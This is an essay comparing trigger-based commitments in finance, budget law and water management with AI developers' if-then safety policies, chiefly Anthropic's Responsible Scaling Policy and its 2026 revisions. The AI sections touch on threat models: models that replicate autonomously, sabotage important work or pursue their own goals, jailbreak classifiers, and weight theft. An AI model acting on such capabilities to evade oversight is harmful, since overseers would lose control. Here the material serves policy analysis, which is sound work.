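Beryl is only partly a fair example of basis risk, though it is often cited as one. Jamaica had bought the bond for extreme disasters and had other arrangements for smaller ones, including a Caribbean insurance pool that paid it more than $16 million after Beryl. A bond that also covered storms like Beryl would have been more expensive. The missing payment may therefore reflect the threshold Jamaica could afford more than any weakness in air pressure as an indicator. A storm that caused damage on Melissa's scale without reaching the pressure threshold would be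 a clearer case of basis risk.

An early estimate put the physical damage from Melissa at $8.8 billion. The bond covered less than 2% of that, so the payment would have been inadequate even if the indicator had matched the damage perfectly.

### Pandemic insurance that waited

In 2017 the World Bank launched the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility to get money to poor countries before an outbreak became a pandemic. Investors took on $425 million of risk through bonds and similar contracts, and donor countries helped pay the premiums. The insurance could pay up to $150 million for Ebola and related viruses and about $196 million for coronaviruses.

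The Ebola trigger required at least 250 deaths, 12 weeks since the outbreak began, and a growing number of cases. At least 20 of the deaths had to be in a second country.

The Ebola outbreak that began in eastern Congo in August 2018 lasted almost two years and killed nearly 2,300 people. It reached Uganda, but health workers contained it there after a handful of cases, so the condition about a second country was never met and the insurance paid nothing. The facility's separate cash fund, which a committee could release at its discretion, provided about $61 million for Ebola in Congo.

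Olga Jonas, an economist who had worked on pandemics at the World Bank, argued in *Nature* in 2019 that the bonds were designed to fail. An outbreak is cheapest to stop when it is small, and the conditions ensured that help would come only when it was large. The World Bank replied that the insurance was meant for outbreaks that spread across borders. As with Jamaica's bond, this defends the contract's terms but does little to show that they served the facility's stated aim, because the best way to prevent an international epidemic is to stop it in the first country. Under these terms, Uganda's success in containing the disease made a payment less likely.

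COVID-19 did meet the conditions, but slowly. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency on January 30, 2020, and more than 250 people had died by early February. The 12 weeks ran until late March. The firm responsible for the calculations then had to confirm that cases were growing in the countries covered, which it did only in mid-April. By then the official worldwide death toll was above 130,000. The full $196 million went to 64 countries, an average of about $3 million each.

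A 12-week wait is a reasonable way to filter out small outbreaks that die down on their own, but an outbreak that doubles every week grows about 4,000-fold in that time. The delay therefore loses the most opportunity to respond in the outbreaks that the insurance was meant to catch. The World Bank decided not to renew the facility after its first term.

Each condition made a false alarm less likely, but payment had to wait until the last one was met. The Federal Reserve's 2020 promise worked the same way. American bank regulators, by contrast, can act when a bank fails any one capital test. A single reasonable-sounding phrase can add this kind of delay to an AI policy. For instance, Anthropic's threshold for faster AI progress requires AI to be a plausible cause of the speed-up. That guards against reacting to a coincidence, but settling the question could take months after the speed-up itself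 is clear.

### Paying before the flood

The Jamuna river in Bangladesh floods most years, and in bad years it destroys the crops and homes of people living along it. Aid agencies traditionally arrive afterwards. In 2020 the United Nations tried a system that would release aid money when a flood was forecast.

The trigger had two stages. If a forecast about ten days ahead showed a high probability of severe flooding, agencies would get money and prepare. If a forecast about five days ahead showed severe flooding, they would start distributing aid. Forecasts crossed the first threshold on July 4, and the UN's emergency fund released $5.2 million. They crossed the second a week later. The World Food Programme sent about $53 each to 23,434 households, roughly $1.2 million in all, much of it before the flood peaked. The flood was one of the worst in decades.

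The economists Ashley Pople, Ruth Hill, Stefan Dercon and Ben Brunckhorst evaluated the payments by comparing families who had been paid with families on the list who had missed out for administrative reasons. During the flood, those who received money were 36% less likely to go a day without eating. Three months later they were still eating better, had lost fewer of their assets and had borrowed less on expensive terms. A smaller Red Cross programme on the same river in 2017 had shown similar benefits.

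The study compares families who received the money with families who didn't, so it is stronger evidence that cash helps than that it helps more when it arrives early. It also covers only one flood, which the forecasters predicted correctly, so it can't show how often the system would pay out for floods that never came.

That second gap matters less than it would for most triggers. If the river had not flooded, some poor families would have had an extra $53, which would still have helped them. Because a false alarm costs so little, even a modest probability of flooding justifies paying under the cost-loss rule. The two stages reduce the cost further, because the earlier, less certain forecast only starts preparations.

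Jamaica's payment after Hurricane Melissa shared some advantages with the Bangladesh system. In both cases, outside experts measured the indicator, using long records of earlier storms or floods and methods that nobody had reason to dispute. The money was already available, and the people in charge had agreed on who would receive it. But Jamaica's bond paid for recovery after the harm, so it didn't need lead time. Only the Bangladesh system had to act before the danger arrived, and it relied on a dated forecast to do so. Forecasters could test that kind of forecast every flood season, and it covered no more than the next ten days.

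Nobody has a comparable record for forecasts of dangerous AI capabilities, so copying the trigger would be premature. It is easier to copy the practice of choosing early responses that waste little if the alarm is false. For example, better protection against the theft of model weights is useful even if the model turns out to be harmless, so a developer can start on it after a weak early warning. A long pause in development doesn't have that benefit if the warning was wrong.

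## Triggers that were ignored, suspended or rewritten

Even when a trigger fires in time, the people who must respond may refuse or change the rule first. Budget law has several well-documented examples, because governments have often tried to limit their own future spending.

### Automatic cuts to the US budget

In 1985 the US federal deficit was about 5% of national output, and Congress could not agree on how to reduce it. Congress passed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which set a maximum deficit for each year and required a balanced budget by 1991. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Budget Controls in Effect Between 1985 and 2002* explains that the Act itself contained no measures to reduce the deficit. If the deficit exceeded a year's limit, the president had to issue a sequester order, which cancelled enough spending to meet the limit. Half of the cuts would come from defence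 and half from other programmes, so both parties had a reason to reach a deal first.

The first order, for $11.7 billion, took effect in March 1986. That July the Supreme Court ruled that the official who calculated the cuts could not do so, because Congress could dismiss that official and only the executive branch could carry out cuts. According to Budget Counsel's *Summary of BBEDCRA 1987*, a September 1987 law gave the job to the White House budget office. The law also raised the deficit limits and put off the balanced budget by two years.

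| Fiscal year | Limit under the 1985 law ($bn) | Limit under the 1987 law ($bn) | Actual deficit ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 172 | – | 221 |
| 1987 | 144 | – | 150 |
| 1988 | 108 | 144 | 155 |
| 1989 | 72 | 136 | 153 |
| 1990 | 36 | 100 | 221 |
| 1991 | 0 | 64 | 269 |

The government missed its deficit limit every year, often without large automatic cuts. The trigger depended on a forecast made around the start of the fiscal year, and later growth in the deficit didn't require any cuts. The budget office worked for a president who wanted to avoid the cuts, and an optimistic forecast of economic growth made the deficit look smaller. Congress could also move costs into a fiscal year whose deficit had already been checked, as when it moved a military payday from October 1989 to September.

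By 1990 optimistic forecasts could no longer hide how far the deficit exceeded its legal limit. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank, describes an initial report that put the deficit more than $100 billion over the limit, which would have meant cutting non-exempt programmes by roughly 50%. Congressional leaders and President George H. W. Bush negotiated a replacement, the Budget Enforcement Act, which limited the spending that Congress approves each year and required new tax and benefit laws to pay for themselves. Some deficit targets remained, but according to a congressional report reproduced in Budget Counsel (2017), the president could adjust those for 1994 and 1995 when economic estimates changed. Congress now set rules for its own decisions instead of trying to directly control the deficit, which depends partly on the economy.

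The original Act had some success. The Heritage Foundation's *Save the Gramm-Rudman Sequester*, written while the 1987 limits were in force, argues that earlier tax increases had only paid for more spending and that the Act changed this. The deficit fell below 3% of national output by 1989, although economic growth helped. The 1990 deal included tax increases and spending cuts worth nearly $500 billion over five years. Bush, who had promised not to raise taxes, might not have agreed to it without the threat of the automatic cuts.

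### France, Germany and the 3% limit

Members of the European Union agree to keep their budget deficits to 3% of national output. Under the rules in force in 2003, the European Commission, the EU's executive, reported a breach, and the national finance ministers decided whether the deficit was excessive and recommended a correction. If a euro country did too little, the ministers could give it formal notice and eventually fine it. Giving notice required two-thirds of their weighted votes, excluding that country's.

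France and Germany both exceeded the limit in 2002 and 2003. In November 2003 the Commission asked the ministers to find that neither country had done enough and to give both of them notice. The proposal did not win enough votes. France and Germany could each vote on the other's case, and other governments could imagine needing the same favour. The ministers instead passed a weaker text, in which they welcomed both countries' promises to get below 3% in 2005 and suspended the procedure in the meantime (Mondaq, *ECJ Overturns Council Suspension of Deficit Proceedings Against Germany and France*, 2004).

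The Commission sued, and the Court of Justice ruled in July 2004. *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-27/04* (2004) rejected as inadmissible the complaint that the ministers had failed to give notice, because without the required majority they had made no decision that the Court could annul. But the Court did annul the suspension. The ministers could vote against enforcement, but the Court reasoned, according to Agence Europe (2004), that they could not set aside the treaty's rules and follow an "alternative procedure".

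Barthelemy (2004), in *Court Annuls EU Ministers’ Deficit Decision*, reports that the Commission's president thought the ruling confirmed the role of the deficit rules, while Germany praised the rules' flexibility. The economist Daniel Gros told VOA that the ministers still made the final decision on fines. King (2004), in *Commission go-slow over budget deficits*, likewise concluded that the ministers seemed free to ignore any new recommendation. In 2005 the EU's governments relaxed the rules, and neither France nor Germany ever paid a fine.

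After the euro crisis the EU reversed the voting rule. Since 2011, a fine that the Commission recommends for a euro country takes effect unless a large majority of ministers votes against it. The new rule had its first real test in 2016, when the ministers found that Spain and Portugal had not done enough to reduce their deficits, but the Commission recommended fines of zero. The reform had made it harder for ministers to block a fine, but the Commission could still choose not to recommend one.

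### Medicare's warning and its missing board

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people over 65 and some disabled people. Under a 2003 law, its trustees project each year whether general tax revenue will pay for more than 45% of its spending in any of the next seven years. According to the Senate Budget Committee, the trustees issue a funding warning if they find two years in a row that it will, and they issued the first one in April 2007. The president must then propose legislation, which Congress is supposed to consider quickly. Nothing happens to Medicare if the president and Congress don't act.

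President George W. Bush sent Congress a proposal in 2008 in response to a Medicare warning, and that July the House voted to delay it, according to the trade newsletter Eli's Rehab Report (*Breathe Easy*). The Congressional Research Service's *Medicare Trigger* lists 11 annual warnings between 2007 and 2021. Bush's was still the only proposal, and Congress had enacted nothing in response to any of the warnings. The 2020 edition of *Medicare Trigger* notes that a majority in either chamber can change the special procedures. They still appear in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Constitution, Jefferson's Manual, and the Rules of the House of Representatives* for the 2025–26 Congress.

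Politicians had a defensible reason to ignore the warning. Congress designed Medicare's coverage of doctors' services and prescription drugs to be funded mainly by general taxes, so the share of Medicare spending that comes from those taxes can pass the 45% threshold even if no money is wasted. Raising payroll taxes would lower that share without reducing spending.

Congress made a much stronger attempt in 2010 with the Independent Payment Advisory Board. If Medicare's chief actuary projected that spending per person would grow faster than a target, the 15-member board would propose savings, which would take effect unless Congress found equivalent ones. If the board produced no proposal, the health secretary had to write one, so leaving the seats empty would not have disabled the trigger.

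No president ever nominated a member to the board, but no trigger was ignored, because spending grew slowly and the actuary never found that it would exceed the target. In 2017 the trustees expected the first such finding in 2021. Congress abolished the board in February 2018, with support from both parties. The 2010 law had tried to prevent this by allowing abolition only through a special procedure in 2017 that needed a three-fifths majority. Congress did not complete that procedure in time and passed an ordinary law the following year.

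### The level of Lake Mead

The Colorado River supplies about 40 million people in seven US states and Mexico. Lake Mead stores its water for Arizona, California and Nevada. In 2007, after negotiations with the states, the federal government adopted guidelines that fixed in advance the cuts for each level of the lake. Every August the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the dams, projected the lake's level for the following January 1. If the projection was 1,075 feet above sea level or lower, Arizona and Nevada together lost 333,000 acre-feet of water for the year (an acre-foot is about 1.2 million litres). The cut rose to 417,000 acre-feet if the projection was below 1,050 feet, and to 500,000 if it was below 1,025 feet. A 2019 agreement added further cuts, including some for California if the lake fell far enough.

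In August 2021 the projection for Lake Mead crossed the first threshold. Cuts took effect in 2022 and in every later year, and no legislature had to vote for them. For 2026, the projected level was 1,055.88 feet. *More Dire Colorado River Reservoir Forecasts Reinforce Urgent Need for Action* (Moran, 2025) gives the resulting cuts as 18% of Arizona's annual share, 7% of Nevada's and 5% of Mexico's.

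The government bent the rule once. In 2022 it held back 480,000 acre-feet in Lake Powell, the large reservoir upstream, to protect the dam there, then calculated the next year's cuts as if that water had reached Lake Mead. This kept the official level above 1,045 feet, the level at which California would have had to start contributing. There was a case for the adjustment, since the government itself had kept the water from the lake, but it made the cuts smaller in a year when the river was very low.

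The larger problem was that the cuts were too small even when everyone obeyed. The Department of the Interior's *Record of Decision* (2026) puts evaporation and other losses at and below Lake Mead at about 1.3 million acre-feet a year, more than double the largest cut in the 2007 guidelines. The river was also shrinking. Its natural flow averaged about 14.7 million acre-feet historically but only 11.2 million between 2020 and 2024 (The Water Desk, *Fearing ‘catastrophic impacts’ from water cuts, Nevada sues feds over Colorado River*). Emergency deals helped, including one to save 3 million acre-feet by 2026 (Las Vegas Review-Journal, *Biden administration approves interim Colorado River cuts*). But by August 2026 Lake Mead and Lake Powell together held less water than at any time since Powell began to fill in 1963. The department concluded that the guidelines were "not robust enough".

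They expired on September 30, 2026, and the seven states had not agreed on a replacement. In August the Department of the Interior had issued its own ten-year framework, with detailed rules for the first two years. The department's *Operating Guidelines* (2026) cut supply to Arizona, California and Nevada by 1.25 million acre-feet a year in 2027 and 2028. Arizona would lose 760,000 acre-feet of that, California 440,000 and Nevada 50,000. If the states do not complete the agreements this division requires, the interior secretary will divide the cut under existing law.

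The new cuts at Lake Mead depend on the year instead of the lake's level. If the lake seems likely to fall below 1,010 feet, the secretary only has to consult the states, tribes and others. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Future Colorado River Operations* (2026) explains that the rules are meant to provide certainty about water use, and certainty was also the main advantage of central banks' dated guidance. Lake Powell still has triggers that reduce the water released from it if its projected level falls too far.

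The framework would allow much larger cuts later, up to 3 million acre-feet a year. *Nevada sues Interior over cuts to 'already meager' Colorado River water allocation* (Heath, 2026) reports that Nevada could lose up to 213,556 of its 300,000 acre-feet. Nevada sued in August to have the framework set aside, and Arizona asked to join the case in October (Casanova, 2026, *Arizona Joins Nevada’s Lawsuit Challenging Federal Colorado River Plan*). In early November the federal government was asking for more time to respond (Klepp, 2026, *Federal government seeks more time to respond to Arizona's Colorado River lawsuit*). *Nevada launches legal war over Trump’s Colorado River plan* (E&E News) warns that a court order pausing the framework could also endanger the two-year rules.

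### Four features that affect compliance

The cases differ in who bears the burden of the response, who certifies that the indicator has crossed the threshold, what happens if nobody acts, and how easily somebody can change the rule.

| Rule | Who bears the cost | Who certifies the crossing | If nobody acts | How to escape or change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gramm-Rudman-Hollings | Defence and non-exempt domestic programmes | White House budget office, from 1987 | Cuts happen | Ordinary law |
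| EU deficit procedure, 2003 | The government in breach | Finance ministers, on the Commission's advice | Nothing happens | Withhold a two-thirds majority |
| Medicare warning | Politicians who propose savings | Medicare's trustees | Nothing happens | Ignore it, or a majority vote in one chamber |
| Medicare board | Mostly hospitals, doctors and insurers | Medicare's chief actuary | Cuts happen | Ordinary law |
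| Colorado River, 2007 | Water users, above all in Arizona | Bureau of Reclamation | Cuts happen | Federal decision after consulting seven states |

The burden of a response matters most when the people who would bear it can also stop the response. The finance ministers were judging colleagues who might later judge them. On the Colorado River, the federal government controlled the dams and lost no water itself, while Arizona's farmers could not vote to keep their supply. Arizona had also accepted the schedule 14 years before the first cut, when nobody knew how soon it would come. This reduced the problem of time inconsistency, because Arizona could not easily leave the deal by the time it had reason to regret it.

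Independent certification was of little use when no action followed. Medicare's trustees issued 11 warnings, and hardly anyone disputed the arithmetic, but Congress did nothing. A certifier that lacks independence can still do harm, as the White House budget office did with its optimistic forecasts.

The default made a clearer difference. Congress could escape the Medicare warning by doing nothing, but to escape the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings cuts it had to pass a law that the president would sign, which forced Congress and the president to negotiate.

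How easily a rule can be changed depends on how many people have to agree and whether they want the same thing. The Colorado guidelines were only an administrative decision, so they were formally weaker than an act of Congress. But the seven states had conflicting interests, and any of them could have lost water if the deal were reopened. The Medicare board had special protection against repeal, but that protection did little when most members of Congress disliked the board.

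### Whether automatic rules bind better

These cases give some support to the claim that automatic rules bind better than discretionary ones. The two rules that relied on a further decision, the EU procedure and the Medicare warning, produced no fines and no legislation. Among the automatic rules, the Colorado guidelines produced cuts every year from 2022, and Gramm-Rudman-Hollings produced at least some cuts and a large budget deal. But five well-known cases are weak evidence, and the automatic rules also differed in other ways, such as who bore the losses.

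An automatic rule holds only while accepting the response is less painful than changing the rule. Politicians let $11.7 billion of cuts go ahead in 1986 because stopping them was not worth the trouble, but they changed the rule in 1990, when more than $100 billion was at stake. A harsher automatic response is therefore not always a stronger deterrent, because people may expect politicians to cancel it.

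Even modest cuts won't survive if they are easy to cancel. Under a 2010 law, the government must cut spending automatically when new legislation adds to the deficit. The law caps Medicare cuts at 4%, and the House Budget Committee Democrats' *Republican Betrayal Triggers Medicare Cuts* (2025) explains that they take effect unless Congress prevents or postpones them. KFF's *House Reconciliation Bill Could Trigger $500 Billion in Mandatory Medicare Cuts* (2025) calculated the cuts that one bill would trigger if Congress took no further action. But Congress had never let these cuts take effect, and in November 2025 it prevented them again. It can do so by adding a few lines to a large bill that has to pass anyway.

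For AI, this favours a series of moderate automatic steps over a single drastic one. If the only response to a dangerous test result is to shut down a company's main product, legislators will come under heavy pressure to change the law as soon as a model fails the test. They are more likely to accept a rule that first restricts who can use the model and requires better security. The Colorado guidelines show the risk of making the steps too moderate, since people may obey them for years while the danger grows. The steps would need to become stricter if the indicator kept getting worse.

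### When a rule no longer fits

Politicians who override a rule may also be right to do so. The US economy was entering a recession in 1990, and cutting many programmes in half would have made it deeper. A fixed deficit limit requires the largest cuts when they do the most harm, because recessions reduce tax revenue. Germany's government could make a similar argument in 2003, when its economy was stagnant. Romano Prodi, president of the Commission that took the ministers to court, had called the EU's deficit rules "stupid" in 2002 because they were so rigid.

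People who want to escape a rule can nearly always find a reason it no longer fits. An exception is easier to trust if it was written into the rule before anyone knew who would benefit. When Covid struck in March 2020, the EU used a clause it had added in 2011 that let every member depart from the normal budget requirements in a severe downturn. In 2003, by contrast, its finance ministers made up an exception for two of the largest members, a year after Portugal had cut its budget under the same procedure.

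What replaces the rule also matters. When Congress dropped its deficit limits in 1990, it adopted new controls and a large package of savings at the same time. It later abolished the Medicare board without putting another limit on the programme's growth. An AI law could require a regulator who waives a safeguard to explain why it no longer fits and name another that protects against the same danger. Someone other than the developer should have to approve the waiver, because the developer has a commercial interest in releasing the model.

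## If-then commitments by AI developers

AI developers write most of their own if-then commitments, judge for themselves whether a model has crossed a threshold, and approve their own changes to the rules. Some laws now require large developers to publish such policies, but the developers still choose most of what goes into them.

### How a commitment works

In Karnofsky's example, a model crosses the capability threshold if its advice would give a novice a substantial chance, perhaps above 10%, of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The novice has a college education and a moderate amount of time and money, but no relevant expertise.

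The developer may then offer the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined user from getting the advice, and it must store the model so securely that a terrorist group would be very unlikely to steal the weights. Secure storage is necessary because anyone who has the weights can remove the model's restrictions. A developer that can't meet both requirements must not release the model or even keep it. In practice, it would have to pause development when tests suggested that the ability was near.

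Limit evals, the harmless laboratory trials that come closest to the real task, are slow and expensive, so Karnofsky suggests using human experts to design cheaper tests. An expert plays the part of a future AI model and advises novices by text message. Evaluators can use the transcripts to find where novices get stuck and which advice helps them, then check whether a real model gives equally good advice at those points.

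The quickest tests are written questions about biology or chemistry, which serve mainly to rule out weak models. Evaluators may miss an ability by using the wrong prompts or tools, or credit a model with an ability when it has only memorised similar questions.

### From one company to twelve

Karnofsky and METR developed the idea in 2023. They hoped that published standards would push developers to build safeguards quickly, give legislators tested practices to copy, and help people agree about the risks. Karnofsky says that a voluntary pause in AI development was never a central aim.

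Anthropic adopted the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the safety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. ASL-2 covered the models of the time, and ASL-3 was for models that could substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. Anthropic (2026) explains that it left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined because it could not yet tell what safeguards such models would need. It expected some of those safeguards to be impossible for one company to achieve, and hoped that by then governments would see the danger and help.

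OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul that same month, sixteen companies promised to publish their own frameworks before the next summit, in France in early 2025. They agreed to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable and, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds.

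By GovAI's count, 12 companies had such frameworks by early 2026, and Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated one in 2025. In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries. The frameworks did poorly, scoring between 8% and 35%. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%. Hardly any of the companies had put a number on the risk they would accept or said which capabilities would make them pause development.

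These scores rate documents, and a company may be more careful than its framework requires. But the missing pause thresholds matter, because the Seoul promise not to develop a model "in the extreme" means little if nobody has defined which cases count as extreme.

### Anthropic activates its safeguards

Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 safeguards on May 22, 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had not found that the model could help a novice make a weapon. But its policy required a positive case that a model was far enough from the threshold, and Anthropic no longer felt able to make one.

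The safeguards included classifiers, which are separate AI systems that block dangerous content in users' requests and the model's answers. Anthropic also paid outsiders to find jailbreaks and tightened the security of its model weights. Karnofsky, who joined the company in January 2025 to work on the policy, thinks its models would have been easier to jailbreak without the commitment. Many teams had to cooperate on the classifiers, and a published requirement gave them a reason to prioritize that work. He is unsure whether the work deserved so much of their effort.

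Eight days before activating the safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it was about to apply. The standard had required protecting the weights against sophisticated insiders, except highly sophisticated ones working for a state. The revised version excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the weapons threat came mainly from large numbers of users bypassing the filters, and that few employees could steal a model. That is plausible, but outsiders could hardly tell whether Anthropic had changed the standard because it was wrong or because it was hard to meet.

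### The zone of ambiguity

Nine months after the activation, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could not make a strong case that they were safe, but passing was not strong evidence of danger either. Anthropic calls this the "zone of ambiguity".

A hypothetical example shows why quick tests leave it unclear whether a model is dangerous. Suppose that 20% of new models are dangerous, that every dangerous model passes a written test, and that 60% of harmless models pass it too. A model that fails is certainly harmless, but a model that passes has only a 29% chance of being dangerous. If models in general improve until 90% of the harmless ones pass, a model that passes has a 22% chance of being dangerous, barely more than the 20% before the test. A 22% chance is too high for a developer to call the model safe, but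 too low to persuade competitors to hold back their own models.

Harder tests should narrow the zone, but they take too long. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies were complete. If a trial takes nine months from design to publication, and capability doubles every 3.6 months, as METR's time horizons do, the newest models will be nearly six times as capable on that measure when the results come out. (Practical biology may well improve more slowly.)

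Despite the delay, if a trial finds that a model is dangerous, newer models are probably dangerous too, but a finding of no danger is only weak evidence that newer models are safe. A developer that wants to show its latest model is safe would therefore have to keep starting new trials, and might never have a current result.

Ambiguity about whether a model had crossed the ASL-3 threshold caused little trouble, because the safeguards were practical enough for Anthropic to add as a precaution. Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to expect a single threshold that a model would cross early enough to prevent harm but late enough for the evidence to convince governments. A careful developer may become worried long before it can persuade others, and if it paused alone in the meantime, the pause could look like a false alarm.

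### What changed in version 3.0

Anthropic had amended its policy several times before 2026. In October 2024 it changed the threshold for AI that could copy itself and survive on its own into a "checkpoint". Reaching it would prompt more testing and faster preparation but would no longer automatically require stronger safeguards. Anthropic also admitted falling short of its first policy in small ways. For example, it finished one set of tests three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model.

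The change in February 2026 was much larger. Anthropic described its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped that pledge and separated what the company would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do. The table shows both for the thresholds in version 3.4, the July update.

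| Capability threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| AI gives people with basic technical training significant help with existing kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Keep the ASL-3 safeguards or better | Make a strong case that individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| AI replaces the scarce experts needed to develop new kinds | Extend those safeguards to more uses and advise policymakers | Make the same case for well-funded teams, probably with security that could stop most state-backed thieves |
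| AI has the access and ability to sabotage important work | Report on its models' abilities, monitoring and overall risk | Make a strong case that AI will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier |
| AI automates or dramatically speeds up AI research | Research better security, log all critical development work, test its models' alignment and publish the findings | Defend against states and against malicious insiders, including the chief executive |

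The stronger security in the third column was previously a requirement for Anthropic itself, at least in outline. The company weakened its promise about future safeguards, but GovAI stresses that it did not remove any already in place.

Anthropic also removed radiological and nuclear risks from the policy, and a reference to cyber operations as a capability it was still assessing. Two months later, Claude Mythos Preview completed the UK institute's simulated network attack.

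Another change concerned AI research. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing its own goals if that model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. On February 10, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold, but said that ruling it out was becoming harder and involved more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a report on sabotage risk anyway. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the threshold with a much higher one, which a model would cross if it could compress two years of AI progress into one.

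Anthropic replaced the pledge with two kinds of public document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets goals for safety work. The company grades its own progress on these goals and does not treat them as hard commitments. Risk Reports, published every three to six months, describe what its models can do, which safeguards protect them and how much risk remains. The reports also cover some models used only internally. An outside expert must review a report if it covers a model that has crossed the AI research threshold and the public version omits information readers need to judge the risk.

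Anthropic has since amended the policy four times:

- Version 3.1, in April, stated that the company could still pause whenever it thought a pause appropriate. It also clarified that the research threshold concerned the pace of AI progress and not the productivity of researchers.
- Version 3.2, later that month, let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body whose members own no shares in the company, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.
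- Version 3.3, in May, redefined the threshold for new kinds of weapons.
- Version 3.4, in July, let the company restrict the complete Risk Reports to as few as 200 employees and changed the research threshold again.

Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as current on December 2.

The repeated changes to the research threshold show how hard it is to define. Under version 3.4, for example, if progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI tools and the tools double it, the threshold is not crossed, because overall progress is no faster than before. Anthropic defends this exclusion by arguing that the threshold is for self-improvement that keeps accelerating, and a steady pace may stay steady.

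### Why Anthropic changed it

Anthropic gave three reasons for restructuring the policy. The zone of ambiguity had weakened the public case for action. Politicians had become hostile to regulation and more interested in competitiveness and growth. And no company acting alone could meet the requirements for the most capable models. For example, it cited a RAND report that found that security able to stop the best-resourced state hackers was "currently not possible".

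All three stemmed from a collective action problem. If Anthropic paused while less careful developers continued, those developers would set the pace of development, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. The company said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gives more weight to the old policy's effects inside the company. Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well cross the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to build the required defences by then without pausing, possibly for years, or slowing down almost as much. If staff had declared that a model had crossed a threshold, they would therefore have severely damaged the company's business and, in his view, done little to benefit the public. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked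 the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable judgements, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

The ASL-3 goals were ambitious but achievable, and teams worked hard to meet them. The ASL-4 goals seemed so remote that staff could only try solutions that were unlikely to work, or make general improvements and hope for more time.

The pressure Karnofsky describes is real, and it resembles the White House budget office's temptation to publish optimistic forecasts. But Anthropic didn't have to drop its pledge to pause because of it. The pressure exists because the people who judge a model work for the company that would have to pause. Anthropic could have kept the pledge and given that judgement to an outside body. Karnofsky replies that outside review is still experimental, and that few organisations have both the expertise and the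 independence to do it. That is a good reason to be cautious about relying on reviewers in 2026, but a weaker reason to drop the pledge before trying them.

The collective action argument is stronger, since an outside evaluator can't make competitors stop. Its weakness is that every developer can make it. GovAI adds that a company that believes this argument should campaign harder for regulation, and that Anthropic seemed to be doing less than its own argument implies it should.

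### The charge of a broken promise

Critics accused Anthropic of breaking a promise. They had understood the policy as a commitment to stop if the company could not make its models safe, and some had trusted or joined the company partly for that reason.

Karnofsky answers that Anthropic could always revise the policy, which had always contained a provision for competitors who did not follow similar rules. He accepts that the company was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. He regrets that people treated a first attempt as sacred, and says he would have proposed something far less ambitious if he had expected that. He thinks people should judge a revision by whether it reduces risk, rather than presume that any loosening is dishonourable.

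Both sides have a point about the text. A "public commitment not to train or deploy" is unusually clear for a corporate promise, and a reader should not need a footnote to learn that it depends on competitors. But the footnote was there, and critics who had read it knew the pledge was conditional. The dispute is harder to settle because Anthropic never used the exception. It removed the promise before keeping it required a major sacrifice, so nobody can know whether the company would have paused.

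Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI had mixed views of the change. Their first reaction was rather negative, because dropping the pause pledge makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks. A company that breaks such a pledge attracts much more scrutiny from the public, and perhaps from regulators, than one that publishes a report admitting high risk and carries on. They also feared that other companies would copy the weaker promises without the new reports.

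They became more positive after studying the details. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they thought it better for the company to be honest about that than to leave in place a promise it would not follow. They valued the Risk Reports, especially for covering internal models, but noted that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to leave out. They thought the company could have made more promises that did not depend on competitors, such as a minimum number of safety staff or a board vote before it releases its most capable models.

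### Escape clauses

An escape clause is meant to solve the collective action problem without giving up the commitment. Karnofsky's 2024 version would let a developer stop following its commitments if a competitor that did not follow them was close to building a more capable model. Actual and proposed clauses differ in how easily a developer can use them.

| Clause | When the developer may use it | What it must do |
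|---|---|---|
| METR's proposal, 2023 | Other developers' progress is unacceptably dangerous, and every other way to stop it has failed | Tell staff, the board and governments that its own development is no longer safe |
| Anthropic, 2023 | An extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe | Consult governments and explain itself publicly as far as possible |
| Anthropic, 2024 | A competitor has passed a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Invest heavily in making the case for US regulation |
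| OpenAI, April 2025 | A competitor has released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk |

In 2024, Anthropic made its exception much broader by changing the trigger from an imminent global catastrophe to one careless competitor, which is far more likely. OpenAI added its provision in an update to its Preparedness Framework, and promised that even after an adjustment it would keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

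These clauses make a developer's promise depend on the least careful of its competitors. If each of 11 competitors has a 10% chance of releasing a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, and the chances are independent, there is a 69% chance that at least one will. If every developer has a similar clause, the first release could lead to others, because each developer that lowers its safeguards gives the next one an excuse to do the same.

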